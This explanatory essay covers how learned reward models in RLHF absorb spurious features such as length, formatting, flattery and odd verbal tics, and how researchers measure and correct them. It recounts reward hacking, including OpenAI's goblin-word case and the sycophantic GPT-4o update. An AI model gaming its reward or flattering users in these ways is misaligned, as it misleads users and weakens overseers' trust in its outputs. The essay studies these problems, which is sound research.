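# Removing spurious features from learned rewards when nobody knows in advance what they are

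## How rewards are learned from preferences and what they pick up by accident

Developers usually finish training a chat assistant by giving the language model a numerical reward for each answer and training it to produce answers with higher rewards. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the reward often comes from a second model, which developers train on records of which of two answers people preferred. The second model learns whatever tends to accompany preferred answers, including spurious features, which are properties that predict the learned reward without making an answer better. Developers have methods for correcting familiar spurious features, such as length and flattery, but those that nobody has thought to list are harder to correct.

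OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes an odd case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not look alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in answers using "Nerdy", a playful personality, fond of strangeness, that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of all goblin mentions, nearly eighty times as many per response as other answers.

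The company then compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit. That reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of those answers contain the tic, the model produces it more often, and developers then reuse the model's own outputs as training examples. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI dropped the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5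 had already begun training. OpenAI therefore instructed its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported.

Creature words such as "goblin" were on no list of known reward problems, and the first check included them only because one employee had happened to notice them. The case shows what can happen when a reward contains an unlisted feature. It does not prove that human comparisons introduced the feature, because OpenAI did not say how it built the Nerdy reward. Researchers have documented much more closely how such features enter rewards learned from comparisons.

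### From comparisons to a score

Preference data records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or a model judged better. In the usual procedure, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, which gives any single response a score. Last, they optimise the language model against that score. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It made ChatGPT possible, and it is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes RLHF's role in that process as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

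Nearly all reward models of this kind rest on a formula from the 1950s, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent; a lead of one unit gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over the data. In practice the reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number.

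*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that preference labels record which response won but not why, so a reward model can reproduce unwanted tendencies in the judgments without anyone seeing what drives them. The model lowers its training loss by rewarding any property that is more common among the winning responses.

The imbalances are easy to find. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in about 50,000 comparisons by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response had list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. According to the formula, a reward model whose only input was structure would fit those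 choices best by giving structure a bonus of 0.64 units. A real reward model has much more input than that, and some of the structured answers were presumably clearer. The data don't show whether annotators chose them for their structure or their clarity.

Reward models can also rely on such features more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote pairs of responses in which one version exaggerated a single trait: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, the trait correlated at +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model and at −0.12 with those of human judges. The human sample is fairly small, with 100 pairs per trait and three judgments per pair, but the opposite signs show that the reward model was not just copying a human preference on these pairs.

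Learned rewards may also pick up a preference for single words in the same way. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, asked whether raters' liking for certain words had taught language models to overuse them. Little is public about who the raters were, so Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to choose between scientific abstracts with and without words such as "delve". In a later review, *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) consider preference training a plausible contributor to such overuse, but the exact mechanism unsettled.

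### From a score to a habit

A small lean in the reward would matter little if developers only used it to grade finished text. They use it to change what the model writes. The model under training, or the model whose outputs the reward selects, is the policy. The standard objective is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the model before this stage, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the original one. The number β sets the price of moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a derivation of the exact solution:

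π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the old one with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β. If two responses differ by 0.2 in reward and β is 0.1, the odds shift toward the higher-reward response by a factor of e², about 7.4.

Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward and needs no further training. The system samples N responses, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. This also moves the output away from the original model. The usual formula for this divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound and gives examples where the true divergence is smaller.

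To see how selection affects a slight preference, suppose half of a model's answers to a certain kind of question are good and half are bad, and 5 percent of each contain a nautical metaphor. Raters pick a good answer over a bad one 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.0. Between answers of equal quality, they pick the one with the metaphor 55 percent of the time, a gap of 0.2. A reward model that has learned these preferences perfectly gives 1.2 to a good answer with the metaphor, 1.0 to a good one without, 0.2 to a bad one with it, and 0 to a bad one without. Best-of-N then produces the following results.

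| N | Selected answer is good | Selected answer has the metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 94% | 11% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The last figure follows from the 0.025 probability that a sample is both good and nautical. The winner lacks the metaphor only if none of the 64 samples is both, which has probability 0.975⁶⁴, or about 0.20. By N = 16 there is almost no quality left to gain, so further selection only makes the nautical metaphor more common. Even a 51 to 49 lean among the raters would give the same table, since the bonus only has to break ties.

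The ties make the example extreme. If quality varied smoothly between answers, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in reward units, the same bonus would raise the metaphor's share at N = 64 to only about 8 percent. By contrast, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the metaphor's odds by exp(0.2/β) however quality is distributed, as long as the metaphor is independent of quality. The metaphor's share then rises from 5 percent to 28 percent at β = 0.1 and to 74 percent at β = 0.05.

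Zhang and colleagues removed responses containing lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on what remained. When two responses differed only in whether they contained a list, the model scored the list version higher 51 percent of the time. After they added pairs in which the list version always won, making up 0.7 percent of the data, that figure rose to 77.5 percent. Policies they optimised against such reward models used more lists and bold text than before. The effect was strongest when training repeatedly sampled new responses from the current policy and scored them, as most large-scale RLHF does. Their explanation is that a model can change its formatting far more easily than it can improve its content.

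This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward through behaviour that does not improve what the reward was meant to measure. In the nautical example, it requires only a small error in the reward and enough selection, not the cunning that the word "hacking" suggests.

The best-known public case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic and that the company began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. Lambert notes in a lecture on the episode that offline benchmarks looked good and that users in comparison tests preferred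 the new model. Expert testers had said it felt off, but no evaluation before deployment tracked sycophancy, even though researchers had known about it for years.

### The features that already have names

Four biases recur in work on reward models, and a fifth, answer position, was already known from language models that pick from a list of options. Several of the figures below come from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the public rankings.

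- Length: reward models often favour longer answers whether or not the extra words help, a pattern that the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) connects with raters' difficulty in judging complex answers.
- Formatting: when Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of responses that differed only in bold type, it favoured the bold version 89.5 percent of the time.
- Sycophancy: when a user's message suggested a wrong answer, the five models in Fein and colleagues' tests sided with it on 24 to 63 percent of the questions that they otherwise judged correctly.
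- Confidence: the same models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer came with an admission of uncertainty.
- Answer position: all five also favoured some places in a list of options over others, with deviations of 2 to 28 percent.

A longer answer can contain more information, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes part of the correlation between length and reward to real informativeness rather than error.

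A developer can measure a bias on this list, then penalise it, rebalance the data or remove it from the reward model's internal activations. But the list keeps growing. Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests included jargon and vagueness. Fein and colleagues presented two findings as new for reward models, that rewards depend on answer position and that they rise or fall with how closely a text resembles the writing of particular language models. The second correlation is weak on average, about 0.1, but reaches 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Nobody would notice it by reading answers, and it was presumably there before anyone computed it. Researchers have begun to automate the search for such features, but a search can miss some, and meanwhile the policy continues to train against the whole reward. Dealing with features that have entered the reward but are on nobody's list is a separate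 problem from correcting length or flattery, and a less settled one.

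## What makes a feature of a response spurious

*BA-DPO* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a collection of human preference judgments, the longer response won 73 percent of the comparisons in which it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. A reward model with this difference as its only input would fit those choices best by giving the longer response a bonus of 0.99 units. Whether the bonus is a mistake depends on why the longer responses won. The 73 percent figure is consistent with annotators liking length for its own sake, with their liking the detail that came with it, and with a stronger language model having written most of the long responses.

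*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally describes a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and leaves the analyst to decide what matters in a given application. Calling a feature spurious therefore requires both a factual claim about causes and a decision about what the reward is for.

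Causal graphs help with the factual part. An arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. A confounder is a common cause of A and B (A ← C → B), and it makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. A mediator is a step through which A affects B (A → M → B). Holding a confounder fixed leaves any effect of A on B intact, but holding a mediator fixed removes the part of that effect that runs through it.

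At least four graphs are plausible for length. In the table, "quality" is what developers want the reward to measure, and "label" is the annotator's choice.

| Why length predicts the label | Causal graph |
|---|---|
| Whoever wrote the better answers also wrote longer ones | length ← writer → quality → label |
| Annotators like length itself | length → label ← quality |
| Longer answers contain more useful detail | length → detail → quality → label |
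| Users who want long answers also ask particular questions | prompt ← user's trait → label ← length |

### Sampling, taste and content

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to compare legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced at three levels of quality. The prompts for better work also produced longer work, so the better output was the longer one in 99.3 percent of the 1,530 comparisons. Even if the attorneys had judged substance alone, a reward model could have fitted their labels by counting words, because the prompts were a confounder that affected both length and quality.

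A causal correction can in principle remove this kind of association, since length makes no difference to the label once quality is fixed. But it needs examples that don't follow the usual relation between length and quality, and here there were only about eleven. Filtering can create a similar association without any common cause. Veitch and colleagues describe a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score.

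Annotators may instead respond to length itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people a language model's answers with explanations of varying length and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated answers one at a time rather than choosing between two, so the experiment does not measure preference labels directly. But because the researchers controlled the length, it is good evidence that length can change people's judgments without making them more accurate.

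Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, represent this possibility by separating the true reward from the human label and drawing an arrow directly from the spurious feature to the label. A method that learns only from labels has no valid reason to remove that arrow. Even a perfect causal model of the labels would include the arrow, because length does affect which responses annotators choose. The same is true of the nautical metaphor in the earlier example. If an experimenter inserted metaphors at random, the raters' choices would yield the same small bonus as before, and there would now be proof that the metaphor caused it.

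A developer needs a standard of quality from outside the labels to count the bonus as an error. In mathematics this can be the correct answer, and in medicine it might be a list of safety criteria. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred clinical responses were systematically longer even when they were no better on such criteria. Scores on the safety-critical criteria tended to fall as preference rose, which nobody could have learned from the preferences alone.

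Outside standards also have faults. In Yang and colleagues' study, scores from expert-written rubrics had an average rank correlation of only 0.15 with the intended ranking of the legal work, compared with 0.91 for the attorneys' comparisons. Length may account for part of that gap, since the comparisons would have looked accurate even if the attorneys had simply preferred longer documents.

Many developers now get labels from language models, and some of these models respond to length more strongly than people do. In a global-health evaluation, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, one standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.20 for human evaluators and for GPT-5, by 2.57 for Claude and by 3.38 for Gemini. These ratios combine the effect of length itself with the effect of what longer answers contain. Still, differences this large between judges on one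 task are hard to attribute to the answers.

Longer answers can be preferable because of what they contain. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers made three times as long by repeating the same text lost to the originals. Answers to a prompt that asked for detail won, and deliberately concise answers lost. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the verdict mainly through the amount of information. Their judge was a language model, so the result may not carry over to people, but it is evidence against the idea that judges simply reward word count.

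If longer responses are better because they contain more detail, a correction that removes the whole effect of length also removes credit for that detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two length corrections that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators favour the longer response. Fein and colleagues therefore require only that length alone make no difference to the score when the correctness of the answer stays the same.

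*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) takes a blunter approach to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each tested model's answers with those of a baseline. In the paper's graph, the tested model affects the verdict both directly and through the length of its answers, so length is a mediator. The paper fits a regression to the verdicts and then sets the difference in length to zero. One GPT-4 model's win rate had ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent depending on whether its instructions asked for brevity or detail, and the correction narrowed the range to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. Because the regression has no separate term for useful detail, the correction also discounts detail that rises with length.

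Separating taste from content is difficult even in an experiment. Yang and colleagues went back to 12 of their attorneys with 300 pairs that each had already judged. They kept the excellent output and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one. The share of judgments in favour of the excellent output fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, about two thirds of the excellent outputs' original advantage was due to length. But the longer versions may well have contained more useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues say their calculation cannot separate length bias from substance. A causal correction can help here only if someone can vary length while keeping the content fixed.

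### Users who choose their own questions

In the table's remaining graph, the user's expertise influences both the prompt and the label. Suppose clinicians ask technical questions and want full answers, while patients ask everyday questions and want short ones. A reward model trained on both groups' choices could learn to favour long answers to technically worded prompts, and would then favour an overlong answer for a patient who pastes in a line from a laboratory report. The error comes from that shared influence, not from a fault in either group's preferences.

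Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, study this kind of confounding with HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dialogue dataset in which some users wanted helpful answers and others wanted harmless ones. The type of prompt matched the user's objective perfectly, so no user with one objective judged answers to the other type of prompt, and a reward model cannot learn from the data how such a user would choose. They vary the strength of the confounding with a parameter ρ, the probability that prompt type and objective agree, which equals 1 in the original data.

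The framework borrows from the analysis of medical trials. The texts an annotator sees are the treatment and the label is the outcome, so the usual assumptions of causal inference apply to preference data. Consistency means that the recorded label is the one this annotator would give whenever the same texts came up. Unconfoundedness means that nothing unrecorded influences both the texts an annotator sees and the annotator's choice. Overlap, or positivity, means that every treatment has some chance of occurring in every relevant situation.

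Overlap cannot hold for whole texts, because almost every long response occurs only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require overlap only for a smaller set of underlying features. The label must depend on the texts only through those features, and every combination of them must have some chance of appearing. In their experiments, accuracy fell as overlap decreased.

Data from ordinary users almost inevitably violates these assumptions because the users write the prompts. If developers recorded each user's objective, they could estimate a separate reward for each group, as long as each group had judged both types of prompt. Assigning prompts to users at random would break the link between objective and prompt. Developers can't do either after the fact with a log of anonymous votes.

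Such logs have other hidden influences too. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's public site for comparing language models, where people write their own prompts and vote between two answers. It warns that a faster answer may seem more fluent or reliable, and that some users may not read both answers carefully. Speed isn't visible in the text, but speed and style both depend on the model that wrote the answer, so a reward model trained on the votes could learn to reward the style of whichever model was fastest.

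Overlap can fail even when the suspected feature is easy to measure. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval's length correction does not check for overlap. If nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, the data contain almost no comparisons at equal length, so the corrected win rate is an extrapolation.

### Counterfactual invariance

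Veitch and colleagues turn the demand that a feature should not matter into a precise condition. Let Z be the feature, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z requires a predictor f to give the same output whichever value Z takes:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

with exceptions of probability zero. Wang and colleagues apply the same definition to reward models, with a prompt and its response in place of X. Two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, in one feature only are a counterfactual pair, and an invariant reward model gives both the same score.

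Ordinary data contains only one member of each pair, such as the 300-word response someone wrote but not the 150-word version the same writer would have produced. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive consequences of invariance that are visible in ordinary data if Z has been measured. These consequences are statistical independences, and the causal graph determines which one applies.

With preference labels, the text causes the label, because the annotator reads the text before choosing. If a confounder links the feature to the label and the data has not been filtered, an invariant predictor must be independent of the feature. For length, long and short responses must then have the same distribution of scores. If the label causes the text, as when a critic decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it, the scores need to be independent of the feature only among texts with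 the same label. Some training methods add a penalty that pushes the reward model towards one of these conditions.

A reward model can satisfy the first condition and still depend on length for every response. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows this with an example using two coin flips, which can be adapted to reward models. Suppose a reward model gives one point to long answers to polite prompts and short answers to blunt ones, and zero to all other answers. Half of the prompts are polite, and length is unrelated to politeness.

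| | Polite prompt | Blunt prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Short answer | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A reward can favor long answers to polite users and short answers to everyone else, yet give long and short answers identical score distributions overall. An independence test would not detect the effect of length, even though changing the length of any answer changes its score. A policy trained on this reward would learn to adjust the length of its answers to the user's politeness. Testing polite and blunt prompts separately would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to suspect that politeness matters.

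Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independence conditions puts any lower limit on how often the two versions of a text receive the same output. Veitch and colleagues had already said that their conditions were necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because independence concerns whole distributions while invariance concerns individual texts. In their experiments, penalties that matched the causal structure did make classifiers less sensitive to edits of the feature, so the conditions are useful in practice even though satisfying them does little to prove invariance.

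The conditions are necessary only if the assumed graph is right. Veitch and colleagues require that the parts of the text unaffected by Z also be statistically independent of Z. The legal outputs in *JudgmentBench* don't meet this requirement, because the better ones were nearly always longer. A reward that measured quality perfectly and ignored length would still score longer outputs higher on average, so it would fail the test.

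Full invariance can also be the wrong aim, because an invariant predictor cannot use anything the feature influences, even information that would be useful in every setting. When length brings useful detail, a reward that is invariant to length must ignore that detail too. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, invariant functions depend only on things the feature does not affect. If length affected every property of a response, an invariant reward could depend only on the prompt and could not rank two responses to it.

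### Measuring a feature's effect on a reward

Testing whether a reward model responds to length is easier than deciding whether it should, because anyone with access to the model can use it to score new texts. The difficulty is producing texts that differ only in length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of estimating a feature's effect on a reward R.

Naively comparing the average rewards of existing responses with and without a feature mixes the feature's effect with the effects of everything else that accompanies it. If the long responses are also better written, length will appear to raise the reward even if it has no effect.

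The second way uses a language model to add or remove the feature. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of response y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. For a response y that starts without the feature, the single-rewrite estimate is

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y).

Language models asked to change one feature of a response seldom change only that feature. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrected typos as well. Comparing the rewrite with the original therefore measures the combined effect of the feature and the corrected typos.

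RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, rewrites the text a second time to take the feature out again, and compares the two rewrites:

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling. To see the cancellation in general, suppose that the reward is a sum a(w) + b(s), where w records whether the feature is present and s stands for everything that the rewriter may alter by accident. Call the side features s in the original, s′ after one rewrite and s″ after two. The estimates are then

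single rewrite: a(1) − a(0) + b(s′) − b(s)

double rewrite: a(1) − a(0) + b(s′) − b(s″).

If the rewriter's side effects follow the same distribution in both directions, b(s′) and b(s″) are equal on average, and only the effect of the feature remains. The original's side features s may be quite different, so one rewrite is not enough. For a response that starts with the feature, the procedure runs in the opposite order.

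Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a feature that should have no effect on the reward, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate is that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, and the double-rewrite estimate is that it has no effect. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the other two estimates moved away from zero.

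The method requires naming the feature under test but not the features that vary with it, which is an advantage when some of those are unknown. But it works only if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and do not interact with the feature in the reward. The first condition is hard to meet for length, because shortening a response deletes material, and a model that then lengthens it must supply something new. The instruction also matters, because asking a model to add relevant information and asking it to pad the text change different features, and only the second isolates length from content.

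On several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with the double rewrite than with the naive comparison, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same procedure on other reward models, which still scored the more verbose version higher in 60.1 percent of pairs. Their sample pair shows how hard it is to isolate length. The short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also specifies aerobic exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so a model might score it higher partly because it contains more information.

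RATE measures how much a feature changes the reward, but not whether it should. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also counted how often the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges. This works well for vagueness, where they disagreed on more than half of the pairs. For list formatting, the reward models chose the list roughly nine times in ten, but people mostly chose it too, so they disagreed on only about 15 percent of pairs. If people like the look of a list rather than its clarity, the reward models have learned a human bias, and comparing them with human judges will not reveal it.

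## Correcting a bias that has been named

A developer who can measure length, and has decided it should not count towards the reward, can remove its effect in several ways. Some methods adjust the finished scores, some change what the reward model learns, and others edit its internal activations. Nearly all of them, including three whose papers call them causal in the title, need either a measurement of the feature or examples made to display it.

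### Adjusting the score

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for each character or token:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − α · length(y).

The developer has to choose α, and a value that suits one reward model may not suit another, because reward models score on different scales. A penalty too small to matter in one can make another favour short responses. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, applied a commonly used penalty of 0.001 units per character to 33 reward models and tested the results on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Accuracy improved, but the average size of the rank correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.29 to 0.21.

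In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) scaled a length penalty to the spread of the rewards and trained policies in three settings. In two of them, the reward failed to rise during training. In the third, average length fell from 94 to 72 tokens, but the answers won only 44 percent of comparisons with those from uncorrected training. These early reward models may have captured little besides length. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to open questions, length accounted for 98 percent of the gain in reward during ordinary training. Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting policy beat the model it started from in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent with the learned reward. Language models judged the comparisons, and they may favour length too.

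Huang and colleagues' own method estimates the penalty from the scores. It treats each score as the sum of a true reward r* and a bias b that depends only on a measured feature c:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(c(y)).

To estimate the bias at 300 words, for example, the method takes the scores of other responses of about that length. It fits a straight line through them, giving the most weight to responses closest to 300 words, and then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Doing this at every length produces a curve, which is subtracted from the scores. The method needs a batch of scored responses and a way to measure the feature, but no new labels or retraining. Calibrating 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one processor.

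The average correlation with length fell to 0.02. Together with the fixed penalty, the method raised RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average. Policies trained on the calibrated scores gained roughly 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate over policies trained on the original scores. The method raised RewardBench scores by 1.86 points when applied to a count of headings, lists and bold text instead of length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also models the shape of the bias rather than assuming that reward rises linearly with length.

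Calibration with local regression assumes that responses of different lengths have the same true quality on average. Suppose that 200-word responses score 1.0 on average and 400-word responses score 1.6. A 400-word response that scores 1.5 beats a 200-word response that scores 1.2, but subtracting the average for each length leaves −0.1 and 0.2, so the longer response loses. If two thirds of the 0.6 gap between the averages came from useful detail, the bias was only 0.2, and the longer response should have won by 0.1. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the gap was all bias or partly quality. In the legal comparisons described earlier, where the better output was almost always the longer one, subtracting the fitted curve would remove most of the difference in quality.

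### Changing what the reward model learns

Another approach trains a separate part of the reward model to capture length, then discards that part. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model with seven billion parameters alongside one with 560 million. The small model received noisy input and a higher learning rate, so that it would learn crude patterns such as length and the large model would learn the rest. They then used only the large model to score the policy's answers. The method didn't need to be given response lengths, but it also didn't guarantee that the small model would learn length, or only length.

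Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made the division explicit. Their reward model has two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. Training fits the sum of the two to the preference data and also minimises

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the correlation within a training batch. This term is smallest when r_L rises perfectly with length and r_Q is unrelated to it. A further penalty keeps the weights behind the two scores at right angles. The policy then trains against r_Q alone. The method needs the length of every response, and *ODIN* considers only cases in which developers can supervise every score but one. It cites a proof that unsupervised separation is impossible without further assumptions about the model and the data.

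On held-out comparisons, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. Yet the quality score was still usually higher for the longer response. It matched annotators' choices 82.4 percent of the time when they had preferred the longer response and 45.4 percent of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Since annotators had preferred the longer response in about 66 percent of the comparisons, the quality score must have been higher for the longer response in roughly 73 percent of them. For the ordinary reward model, the same calculation gives 78 percent. The correlation can be near zero despite this strong tendency because it pools responses to all prompts, while each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt. Some of the tendency may be justified, because the longer responses may have been better.

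Wang and colleagues keep a single score and penalise it for varying with the spurious feature. They sort training responses into bins, such as short, medium and long, and compare the distributions of rewards in every pair of bins. The training loss is

usual preference loss + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where the sum runs over pairs of bins m and m′, P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, searches a family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between two distributions:

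MMD(P, Q) = sup_f (E_P[f] − E_Q[f])².

With a rich enough family, the penalty also applies when bins have the same average reward but a different spread. It pushes the reward towards independence from the feature, which is a weaker condition than counterfactual invariance.

The method needs the value of the feature for every response. To reduce discrimination, for example, Wang and colleagues grouped a list of demographic terms into 60 bins. Their average measure of discrimination was 0.121 with an ordinary reward model and 0.058 with the method.

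The sycophancy experiment used a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the correct answer in 80 percent of pairs and the incorrect answer in the rest. A policy trained against an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67 percent of test prompts. The penalty lowered that share to 62.64 percent, and a variant of the penalty that compares bins separately among chosen and among rejected responses lowered it to 19.78 percent.

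The dataset's construction may explain the difference. Most answers with the phrase were correct, so the plain penalty would penalize even a perfect reward, as it would in the legal comparisons. Among the chosen responses, however, a perfect reward would score answers with and without the phrase alike, so the variant would not penalize it. The variant did worse in a test on film reviews, where it cut accuracy on reviews that mentioned music from 74 to 56 percent, while the plain penalty raised it to 88 percent. So a developer needs to know both what the feature is and how it came to be correlated with the labels.

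In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) added counterfactual pairs to the training data. To create them, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite responses from 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was clearly longer. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, while others changed the content at the same length, for instance by removing details. They filtered out failed rewrites using five length bins and a classifier trained to check meaning.

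Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B. Kim and colleagues classify the pair as length-biased if the model usually reverses its choice when only the length of a response changes. They tested a reward model on pairs where the longer response had won, and 47 percent were length-biased. To correct the bias, they shorten A to the length of B and train the model to prefer B. They also train it to prefer a response to a version of the same length with worse content. The label favouring B comes from the model's reversed choice, not from a person. This assumes that only content can decide between responses of equal length.

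Kim and colleagues tested the retrained reward model on Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter response. Its accuracy rose from 24.9 to 49.3 percent, so it no longer strongly favored longer responses, but it did no better than chance. The policy improved more clearly, with its length-controlled win rate rising from 18.97 to 37.18 percent and its answers shrinking to little more than half their previous length.

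### Editing the activations

Fein and colleagues leave the trained reward model as it is and edit the internal state h from which it computes the score. To find how that state encodes length, they average it over verbose correct answers and subtract the average over concise correct answers to the same questions. After scaling to unit size, the difference is a direction p. The correction removes whatever part of h lies along it:

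h_new = h − (pᵀh)p.

If the score is a linear function wᵀh, the new score is wᵀh − (wᵀp)(pᵀh). When p is the direction for length, the subtracted term is also a length penalty, but it uses the model's internal representation of length, pᵀh, instead of the word count, and the model's own weights set the rate, wᵀp. The developer needs contrasting examples of the feature but not a formula for it. For uncertainty, the examples were pairs of answers that differed only in whether they admitted doubt.

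Of the five biases that Fein and colleagues found in all five reward models, only some yielded to a linear correction.

| Bias | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favoured verbose answers; several newer ones penalised them | Gap between verbose and concise answers narrowed |
| Uncertainty | All five preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones | Reduced in all five |
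| Position | All five favoured some places in a list of options | Significantly reduced in three |
| Sycophancy | All five often sided with a user's wrong suggestion | No reduction without a cost, such as less agreement with correct suggestions |
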